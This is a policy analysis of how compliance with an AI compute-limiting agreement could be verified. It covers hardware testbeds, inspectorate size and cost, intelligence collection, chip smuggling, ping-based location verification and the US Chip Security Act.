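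Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates from tests on H200 hardware that clearing one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or over 24 hours if the tray contains the usual disks. Writing to the disks takes almost all of the longer time. A data centre that kept its disks away from the chips could avoid much of the delay, but someone would have to design it that way. The engineers had to correct their first results because they had left out part of a security requirement, which is a good reason to let outsiders check prototypes early.

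### Lucid's testbed

Lucid Computing is trying to have attackers test a complete system sooner. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the first version adds verification hardware to two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses its clusters for real work. The project is planned to last 18 months and test claims about where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded.

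The system requires several sources of evidence to agree. A small FPGA board starts before the rest of the server, checks its built-in software and signs its power readings. Security features in the processors report which program and model are running, and a programmable network card limits and measures traffic. Another device inside the cluster compares all this with a signed description of the job and issues a receipt. It never copies or keeps the full traffic, which should make the system easier for an owner to accept.

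Lucid does not see the institute's test plan in advance. The red team's attacks will include faked measurements, substituted software, hidden traffic and physical tampering. Lucid has promised to fix every serious flaw the team finds.

One of its targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent. That would be useful in a pilot but not precise enough for State B. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 10 per cent error equals the work of 10,000 chips, enough to reach State A's limit in about four weeks. State B would need other evidence to rule out hidden computing on that scale.

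Lucid Computing says that this is not a system for a treaty. Sixteen chips are far fewer than the 100,000 in a leading data centre, and nobody has yet worked out how to install so many devices and prove that each is in the right place. If the 18 months began in summer 2026, the project would end around the start of 2028.

The cost of each pilot is unclear. If ten people worked on Lucid's for 18 months at $300,000 a year each, their pay would be $4.5 million, several times the price of two servers. Equipment is still scarce for outsiders. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, but does not guarantee any GPUs.

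### Build, attack, then manufacture

The table gives rough estimates of how long each of the three stages that Baker and colleagues recommend would take if they ran one after another. The estimates for added devices draw on Lucid's schedule, and the longer estimates for chips allow time for design and production.

| Stage | Devices added to data centres | New features in chips | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|---|
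| Build and pilot | 1–1½ years | 1–2 years | Money and equipment for added devices; chip makers' help for chips |
| Red-team and repair | 1–1½ years | 1–2 years | Attackers as good as a hostile state's |
| Manufacture and install | 1–2 years | 3–4 years | A buyer, and chip makers' help for chips |
| Total | 3–5 years | 5–8 years | |

Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months for external devices might hold in an emergency if engineers used equipment already on sale. However, hardly anyone would have had time to test the devices' security by attacking them. Their broader forecast of "within a few years" fits the table better.

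Money is the most plausible limit on added devices at the pilot stage. The main parts are on sale, and at least two companies know what to build next and don't need a treaty to continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a verified US-Chinese slowdown called Plan A, says that parts of the equipment for limiting existing data centres to running models are in progress but need more work.

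Progress is uneven, however. Lucid relays an assessment by Amodo that found significant progress on recomputation algorithms. Work on securing the checking computers, reporting results, installing taps reliably and guarding the hardware was behind schedule, and nobody had begun to red-team recomputation. Donors could improve this by funding the neglected tasks separately. A general grant for "AI verification" may just produce another algorithm, because algorithms are cheaper to develop and easier to publish.

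At the red-team stage, people become scarcer than money. Ten excellent hardware attackers for a year might cost $5 million, which several donors could afford. But many of the best work for intelligence agencies, and a donor cannot hire an agency. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a contest run by NIST could do the attacking. An agency also has a reason to keep any weakness it finds secret, so that it can use it against a rival later. A government would have to decide that a secure verification system was worth more than that advantage, so part of the talent shortage at this stage comes from a lack of political demand.

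Lucid's arrangement avoids some of this, because its host already receives government money and has authority over the tests. Its team may be very good but still weaker than the best Chinese or American attackers. Each government would probably want its own specialists to attack the final design before relying on it, whatever a European institute had found.

Manufacturing needs a customer with far more money than donors have. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A in July 2026, put the cost of the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars. Even $1 billion is about 35 times the highest earlier estimate of what donors and Lucid's investors had together put into the field. Governments or data-centre owners could afford it, since a tap costs little compared with what it monitors, but they have no reason to pay until a law, contract or treaty requires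 the devices. A donor could still pay for factory-ready designs or reserve some production capacity, so the first order would not have to wait for either.

### Can one skilled person change the pace?

In a field of about 50 people, one skilled person could probably change the pace of the work at the prototype stage. An engineer who already knows how stock exchanges use FPGAs could save Amodo months of trial and error on fast links. Someone with the right security knowledge might have noticed the missing requirement in the memory tests before Amodo published them.

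Even a small software project can make some progress. *Fides*, an anonymous open-source project, offers test versions of seven of the 17 engineering tasks that Amodo's approach needs, but it runs on simulated data. According to its documentation, no software project can do six of the 17 tasks because they are entirely physical, including installing taps, shielding equipment and guarding the site.

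One person can do much less at the later stages. Independent testing needs at least two teams, since the people who built a device are poorly placed to judge whether it is secure. Even a brilliant engineer cannot make Nvidia change a switch or order a million taps. Someone with authority inside a chip company or a government may be the most likely to change the pace at these stages. For a donor, one excellent hire is therefore worth a lot now, but ten more would not bring a treaty-ready system ten times closer.

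### What money cannot shorten

New chips take years to design and produce, and the old ones remain in use. Suppose that the world's AI computing power doubles every year and that all new chips contain a verification feature. After one year, chips with the feature would provide half the total, and after three years seven eighths. That is quick, but it comes on top of the years needed to design and produce the first such chips. State A could also break its promise with a thousand of the older chips, so an agreement would have to require that those chips be fitted with external devices, locked up or destroyed.

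Security testing also takes a minimum amount of time. Twice as many attackers may find the obvious flaws in half the time, but a repair can create new flaws, so the team has to test again. A state planning to cheat can practise in secret on copies of the equipment until its attack works reliably. Cankaya points out that such an attack would have to defeat every layer of protection at once, every time, because a single failure could expose the cheat. That helps the Verifier only if the layers are independent, which is hard to establish in a few weeks.

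Rivals also have to examine the same devices. American and Chinese engineers could look at a published design tomorrow, but each government would want to see how the actual units were made in the factory, take some apart and watch their installation in the data centre. More money could pay for larger teams and spare units, but it couldn't buy permission to begin. If one side then changed a component, the other would want to examine the device again.

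Military data centres would take longest, because a government may refuse to reveal even where they are. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location. Engineers could build a prototype with an ordinary research grant, but they would still have to show that monitoring equipment could keep working inside the container without revealing the container's location.

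## Would more money produce inspectors and intelligence capacity?

Inspectors and intelligence agencies need much less research than taps or enclosures do. Inspectors can work only where a host government lets them in, but an intelligence agency can start as soon as its own government tells it to.

### What inspectors would do at a data centre

Suppose State A declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s, eight to a server. As Scher and Thiergart suggest, State B's inspectors would begin by counting the chips and installing cameras. They would also check serial numbers against the declaration.

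Inspectors could open a random sample of the 12,500 servers instead of all of them. If State A had moved 1,000 chips to a secret site and left dummies in their place, one server in a hundred would be a fake. By the same arithmetic as for recomputation, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one fake. At five minutes a server, two pairs of inspectors could check the sample in about a day and a half, if they could recognise a dummy that quickly.

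On later visits, inspectors would mostly look for changes. Seals on racks and cable ducts would show whether anyone had opened them. Inspectors would also compare the data centre's logs with its electricity use. If the logs showed idle chips during a week of full power use, State A would have to explain why. Inspectors could also ask each technician separately which servers had gone out for repair and when they came back.

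State B would want some visits at short notice because a violation can be quick. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, deals with slower violations. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the agency estimates how long a state would need to obtain weapons material by each possible route, and inspects the shorter routes more often. Its shortest category is two years or less, whereas State A's data centre could reach the limit of 10^25 FLOP in three days. Visits alone would be too slow to catch such a short run, so at large sites the inspectors' main job would be to protect the cameras, taps and meters that record continuously.

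### The size of existing inspectorates

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, are the obvious models for an AI inspectorate.

| | IAEA nuclear verification | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | €172 million (proposed) | €83 million, including €33 million for verification |
| Inspectors | About 275 around 2021 | 173 in 2005 |
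| Visits a year | 3,136 in 2023 | 210 to industrial sites, planned for 2026 |
| Initial training | Six months | Ten weeks in 2017 |

The IAEA's budget figure comes from its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), and the OPCW's comes from a decision its member states adopted in November 2025. The number of nuclear inspectors is less certain. An IAEA brochure gives about 275, while heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350. The difference may depend on who counts as an inspector. According to IAEA training slides, the agency had 354 people it could draw on for inspections at the end of 2008, made up of 246 inspectors in its main inspection divisions and 108 other professionals.

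The OPCW and the IAEA already have permission to inspect, but both are short of money. The OPCW (2025) decision provides for 210 industrial inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The Indian delegation pointed out in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) that 241 had been the normal number before the COVID-19 pandemic. It urged the OPCW to return to that number, but also praised it for not increasing its budget. According to the EU, the IAEA's members still owed €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of what they were due to pay. So money can limit inspections once governments have agreed to them, but the shortage arises because those same governments have not paid what they promised or have chosen not to provide more.

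### How many inspectors would an AI agreement need?

Suppose an agreement covers 100 large data centres. A team of four visits each one every month for three days, spending half the time on the count and half on seals, logs and interviews. That makes 1,200 visits and 14,400 inspector-days a year.

By coincidence, this is almost exactly the IAEA's workload. The IAEA reports that in 2023 it spent 14,302 days in the field and had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions. An AI inspectorate with the same ratio of field days to staff and money would need about 275 inspectors, 575 other staff and €190 million a year.

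The table applies the same ratios to a small trial and to a stricter agreement. The stricter agreement adds 1,000 smaller sites, and two inspectors spend two days a month at each.

| Agreement | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors | All staff | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: 10 large sites, four visits a year | 480 | 9 | 28 | €6 million |
| 100 large sites, monthly visits | 14,400 | 275 | 850 | €190 million |
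| The same, plus 1,000 smaller sites | 62,400 | 1,200 | 3,700 | €830 million |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. An AI inspectorate wouldn't need laboratories for nuclear samples, but its engineers might expect higher pay than nuclear inspectors get. The trial would probably cost more than the table suggests because even a tiny organisation needs managers, lawyers and secure computers. None of the figures includes taps, trusted computers for recomputation, or a reserve for urgent visits. The OPCW, for example, has a situation centre that can support field teams 24 hours a day (OPCW, 2025).

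Even so, the cost would be small for the governments involved. If each of the 100 large data centres cost $4 billion to build, a year of inspections would cost about 0.05 per cent of their total construction cost. Donors could pay for a trial but not for a full inspectorate. The trial alone would cost about as much as the lower estimate of all donations dedicated to AI verification since 2024.

Training could take longer than raising the money. The IAEA's most recent introductory courses had 11 new inspectors each. Training 275 inspectors in classes of that size would take 25 classes of six months each, or twelve and a half years if they ran one after another and two and a half years if five ran at a time. The OPCW's course is shorter. OPCW (2005) reported that 18 trainees had finished one in eight weeks, and the OPCW says that the chemists and production specialists it recruited in 2017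 took ten weeks. AI inspectors who already knew data centres might need a course closer to the OPCW's, because they would mainly need to learn procedures and how to spot tampering.

Candidates may be easier to find than jobs for them. The IAEA wants outside funding for up to 20 junior posts, and people of more than 100 nationalities have applied. We can't tell from this how good the applicants are, but most AI inspectors wouldn't need the rare skills required to attack hardware. A team could include one or two security specialists, with data-centre technicians, accountants and interpreters in the other places.

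### Inspectors without an agreement

If a donor paid to train 275 inspectors tomorrow, they would have no data centres to inspect. Their knowledge would also go out of date as companies replaced their chips. The IAEA's vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) offered a 36-month contract. Inspectors hired for that long could leave before two governments had agreed on the rules for a first visit.

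The IAEA grew mainly after governments had created work for it. It had eight safeguards staff in 1957 and only 56 in 1969. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required most of its members to accept inspections, and by 1979 the agency had 282 safeguards staff.

Inspectors can also lose access after they have started work. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all inspections in Iran in February because of the military conflict, and had since carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. More inspectors would not have helped. An AI agreement with plenty of money and staff could fail in the same way if a war or a political dispute kept inspectors out.

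Political demand is the binding constraint on inspection. Money and training would matter soon after an agreement, but a government that had accepted foreign inspectors could fairly easily pay for them.

### What intelligence agencies can see without permission

Satellites can photograph a data centre's walls, electrical substations and cooling equipment during construction. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so infrared sensors may also show whether a finished site is running. Koopmanschap and Barten found satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 100 megawatts. Future sites could be even easier to spot. IFP cites a projection that a single training run could need 4–14 gigawatts by 2030, although a developer could split that across several sites.

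Supply chains provide a separate check. Suppose State B's analysts estimate that State A has obtained a million H100s, but can account for only 980,000 of them. The other 20,000 may be broken or sitting in a warehouse, but if they are running, they could reach State A's limit in about two weeks. To notice that only 1,000 were missing, the analysts would need an estimate accurate to 0.1 per cent. Smuggling, resale and broken chips would make such accuracy very hard. Inspectors could improve the estimate by counting the chips at declared sites, so the two methods are more useful together.

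Photographs and chip counts don't show what a data centre is computing, or for whom. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips rented through a cloud service in Thailand. A satellite could have found the building, but to identify the customer, an agency would need an informant, intercepted messages or the cloud company's records.

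### The Institute for Progress recommendations on intelligence

IFP wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and how they use it. The agencies would combine satellite images and infrared sensing with intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip supply chain. IFP compares this to how they track nuclear material to support the IAEA. IFP also thinks governments may want a deal before engineers have finished the verification devices. In that case, intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the checking that the other side was complying.

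IFP also wants the White House to order, in a classified memorandum, a broader intelligence effort on Chinese AI development. The National Security Agency, CIA and FBI would collect information on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, computer systems and chip companies. Specialists in human sources, intercepted communications and counterintelligence would work in one place under common leadership. Analysts of Chinese technology at these and other agencies would have access to all the raw intelligence on the subject, so they could warn when a dangerous development was close or a company was breaking a commitment.

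Most of these proposals need a decision by the American president but not China's consent. They would also need money, but the main difficulty may be competing priorities. Each satellite, linguist or informant's handler can cover a limited number of targets, and AI competes for their time with missiles, submarines and wars. Congress could pay for more satellites and staff, but agencies would still need time to recruit sources and learn what to look for.

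Analysts who understand AI are probably the scarcest input. A general analyst may recognise a cooling tower but miss the significance of a message about a new way to spread training across distant sites. IFP suggests hiring outside AI specialists under contract. Fifty of them at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, which is trivial for an intelligence service. But the whole field of technical AI verification has only about fifty people, and many good candidates would need security clearances. The agencies could reduce the shortage by teaching AI to some of their China analysts, who already have clearances and know the language.

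Donors can do little for secret intelligence, but they can support public research. The IAEA bought 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023, and researchers can buy similar images of data centres. Grants could sensibly fund better methods for finding small sites. Public findings also have the advantage that other governments can check them. If an informant's report led the US to accuse China of cheating, the US could hardly name the informant to prove it.

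Spying may also make inspections harder to negotiate, because the same agencies would target Chinese laboratories, as IFP wants, and help check any agreement with China. An international inspectorate could reduce Chinese suspicion if it chose its own staff and controlled what they took home, but neither government would probably trust it completely.

### What could start before an agreement

Mock inspections need only one willing data-centre owner. The owner could hide some servers and give the site a commercial secret to protect, such as a customer's name. The inspectors would try to find the servers without learning the secret. After a few exercises, the organisers would know how long a count takes, how often inspectors miss a hidden server, and how much confidential information they learn by accident. The exercises would also test the estimate of five minutes a server, which is currently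 a guess.

Chemical and nuclear inspectors both do some of their training at real sites. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness* describes a course in which participants inspected a working plant, reviewed its declarations and dealt with its staff. The IAEA held 34 of its 78 training sessions in the year to June 2025 outside its headquarters, mostly at nuclear sites, and it depends heavily on member states to provide the sites and people. An AI course would need access to a real data centre, but a willing cloud company could provide that without a treaty.

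Training should include the people inspectors will visit. In the same year, the IAEA trained more than 358 experts from 147 states in safeguards subjects, including people who run national systems for tracking nuclear material. If State A's staff keep poor records of repairs and discarded chips, even an honest declaration will contain errors that look suspicious. American and Chinese companies could start keeping better records now. The IAEA also works on inspection methods for new types of reactor while engineers are still designing them, and data-centre builders could likewise plan for seals, cameras and inspectors.

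Whistleblower channels need domestic laws more than research. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security weaknesses, lawbreaking or threats to public safety. IFP supports such protection. These measures could help American officials learn about American companies, but they wouldn't protect an engineer in a secret Chinese laboratory. An international agreement would need a channel that such a person could use safely, and perhaps a promise of asylum. Two governments could design this channel in advance, but neither is likely to encourage its own staff to use it until there is a rule whose violation they could report.

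Preparing procedures and training people before an agreement could allow inspections to begin much sooner. Suppose a new inspectorate needed six months to write its procedures, six to recruit and six to train its first class. It would make its first visits 18 months after an agreement. If tested procedures and a list of trained people already existed, a ten-week refresher course might be enough, and visits could begin in about three months. The two governments would still have to agree on which rooms the inspectors could enter and what they could take away, and those talks could easily last longer than three months.

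The people on the list could keep their ordinary jobs, like military reservists. Forty engineers would be enough for ten teams of four. If each spent two weeks a year on courses and mock inspections, their time would cost about $480,000 a year at $300,000 per person-year, plus travel. That would be a fairly cheap way to keep inspectors available in case they are needed, and the mock inspections would give them useful work in the meantime.

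## Does export-control enforcement supply the missing demand?

The United States already wants one kind of AI verification and is pursuing it without a treaty. It has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers keep getting around the controls. Location verification could help American officials learn where exported chips are, and Congress has spent more than a year and a half on a bill to require it. Export controls might therefore create some of the demand for verification that diplomacy has not.

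### Smuggled chips and the agency that looks for them

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. If they all performed like H100s and worked together, they could reach State A's limit of 10^25 FLOP in about 15 hours. The estimate could be far off, because researchers have to extrapolate from detected smuggling. Separately, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

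Smugglers usually use a shell company in Malaysia or another third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also identifies university purchases as a route. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and they can be diverted at any of these sales.

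Some of the chips may have gone to leading Chinese developers. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports tighter controls, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

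The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls. It had about $191 million in fiscal 2024 for every kind of export control, and a single officer then covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS finds smugglers through trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. These methods do catch people, and indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. But BIS has no routine way to notice that a chip has moved once it has left the factory. In 2025, American authorities resorted to hiding tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

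### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signal had to travel both ways, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2.

Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A landmark in Singapore pings it and gets a signed reply after 2 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China.

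A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If it took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, so it could be in Shenzhen or in Johor on a congested network. The verifier can ping repeatedly and keep the fastest result. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the method is better at clearing honest owners than at proving guilt.

Satellite navigation would be more precise than pings, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals often fail to get through data-centre walls and are easier to fake. Pings give only a rough position because fibre-optic cables slow light to about 200 kilometres a millisecond and rarely run in a straight line. An unexplained round-trip delay of a third of a millisecond shifts the estimate by about 33 kilometres.

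A smuggler could cheat by extracting the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen and putting a copy in an ordinary computer in Johor, which would then answer every ping on time. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead, since these should be harder to copy than a stored key. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. BIS would learn that the chip had stopped responding, but perhaps not until it was already running in China.

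### CSET's assessment of viability and cost

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, is the most thorough study of whether all this is worth doing. It compares physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, judging whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four standards.

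The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of physical inspections and pings. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This result is strong, but it depends on the range of assumptions in the simulations. The researchers would still use inspections to follow up suspicious ping results.

CSET concludes that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Earlier cost estimates were low. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that a software-only version looked feasible and relatively cheap. Transformer reports related estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers, or $2.5–12.5 million a year for all the servers. A chip company could easily pay that, but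 the figure leaves out the cost of people to investigate the results.

Investigations could be the harder part. Suppose the system checks a million chips a month and one in a thousand fails only because of a repair or a network fault. BIS would receive 1,000 false alarms a month. It could clear many of them together, since chips in one data centre often lose their connection at the same time, but someone would still have to phone or visit the owner. Location verification makes each BIS officer more useful, but the agency may also need to hire more of them.

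The researchers expect the method to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but they can't say how much smuggling the higher costs would deter. They also think the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. They recommend letting companies choose among adequate methods during a trial period, after which BIS would decide whether to require a particular one. They say BIS, the chip designers or trusted outsiders should keep track of where each chip is meant to be, even after it changes hands. They would have a BIS-certified third party run the servers, because a chip company that ran them might have to report its own customers.

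### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and other members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The bills would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips. Two months later, in its AI plan, the White House called on the government to explore the same idea.

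The bill became more flexible as it moved through Congress. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 2025, would let exporters use any of four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certificates from an American company that it still controls the chips and can account for them all;
- pings from a trusted landmark server;
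- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce accepts.

Huizenga tried to attach a version of the Chip Security Act to a House bill that August. It evidently did not become law, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a new version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the new text with the original. Rehman reports having no legal training but quotes the provisions at length.

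| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the assessment supports them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two years of the assessment |

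If the March version became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms might not be mandatory until December 2027, and stronger ones might not follow until about the end of 2030, if at all. Rehman also objects to "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Commerce could order surprise visits, but the text does not require them.

The bill could create a large market for verification technology or hardly any, depending on which mechanism Commerce chooses. For AI verification, that choice matters more than the deadlines. If Commerce accepts company certificates, exporters will mostly need accountants and lawyers, but if it requires pings, they will need secure keys, landmark servers and specialists to test both by attacking them.

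Congress is now considering the bill as part of the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version for the House defence bill that begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report which the Office of Senator Banks republished, said in July that the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills would go into a package of amendments to the Senate defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed defence bills by mid-October. The two chambers then had to agree on one text.

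Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations over the Chip Security Act were continuing and that the final text was due in December. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no compromise text. Negotiators therefore appear not to have decided by early December 2026 whether the final bill would include the act.

### Are the mandates untested or easy?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's own representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. The representatives put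 nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

Foster sponsors the bill, so he has a reason to describe the conversation favourably, but other evidence supports him. Researchers had already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can show customers roughly where their chips are. The industry association still has a point about testing, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner proves that the ping works, but not that it would stop a smuggler with a laboratory and a year to extract keys.

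Critics also worry that the mechanisms would make the chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features could give hackers new ways into computers that use the chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that its text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a feature that disables a chip outside an approved area). That answers the fear that Washington could turn off a customer's chips, but only partly answers the hacking objection, since any firmware that replies to outside servers can contain mistakes. How serious those mistakes are will depend on the design, and the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that the defence-bill route leaves little time to debate such problems.

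Some of the bill's supporters would profit from it. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to make location verification central to export controls. GeoComply sells location checks and already advertises them for this purpose on its page *Location verification for export controls*. GeoComply and other companies have signed a letter backing the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Their financial interest is a reason to discount their claims about how well the technology works. But companies are preparing to sell a verification service before any law requires one, which is a sign of the commercial demand that AI verification has lacked.

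### What Nvidia did before the law passed

Three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, Lucid Computing's testbed has 16 chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it includes or what happens to a company that refuses.

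The order of events suggests that a lack of political demand, rather than of money or talent, held back location verification. IAPS described a cheap method in 2024, and Nvidia had ample money and engineers. Nvidia announced a tool about seven months after lawmakers introduced the bill, and made it compulsory for some customers only when Congress was about to question Huang in public. Commercial motives may have contributed, since owners of large data centres also want to monitor their chips' performance. Still, another research grant seems unlikely to have had the same effect.

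The case also gives some support to the view that tools create demand. When lawmakers introduced the bill, they could say that the technology to implement it already existed. Without the earlier research, the industry's claim that tracking was infeasible would have been harder to challenge. But the lawmakers had wanted to stop smuggling long before they settled on a method.

Fleet Intelligence is much weaker than what a treaty would need. It relies on chips signing reports about themselves, which only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support, and a well-equipped adversary might be able to fake a chip's location. Nvidia also runs it for its own customers, and a rival government would have no reason to accept Nvidia's word.

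### China's reaction

Chinese authorities treated the tracking proposals as a security threat almost immediately. In the summer of 2025 they questioned Nvidia about the safety of its chips, and the company replied that the chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. In August it became public that the American authorities had been using hidden tracking devices, which is unlikely to have reassured them. When senators moved to add the Chip Security Act and the two other bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

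China has also held back from buying some American chips that it could have bought legally. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Fear of tracking may be one reason, but China also wants to protect its own chip makers. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the American decision to sell H200s did not appear to change China's push to replace foreign chips. The more China succeeds in replacing them, the fewer Chinese data centres will contain chips with an American location feature.

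### What would carry over to an agreement

Chip inventories are probably the most useful thing that export enforcement could produce. With a record of every chip, State B's analysts would be much more likely to notice 1,000 missing chips than if they relied on trade statistics. The March 2026 bill would allow Commerce to record the location and user of each exported advanced chip, but would not require it to. Rehman argues that the bill should require this, partly because the records could help to verify a treaty. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, separately suggested that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of owner. The records are worth collecting now in case they are needed later, because it would be hard to reconstruct in 2030 where a reseller had sent its chips in 2026.

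Secure identities would also carry over. A key or hardware fingerprint that proves which chip answered a ping could also prove which chip signed a record of its work. Engineers who learn to protect keys from smugglers will have practised against some of the attacks a hostile state would use. BIS officers and private auditors would learn how to count chips in a working data centre, and the companies running landmark servers would learn how often honest chips fail. Hardly anyone now has that experience on a large scale.

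The location itself would be less useful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location and its user's identity as separate things to verify. The US tried to close part of this gap in November 2026 with a rule on remote access. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers then told neoclouds they would get no chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies. A ping cannot show whether a neocloud is renting to them anyway.

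Verifying an agreement to limit training would require even more information. State A could train a forbidden model in a declared data centre that passed every location check. Pings also can't reliably distinguish between nearby data centres. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so a chip could be anywhere in an area of over 3,000 square kilometres. That is accurate enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia and not in China, but an agreement would allow both countries to have chips, and verifiers would need to know which building they were in.

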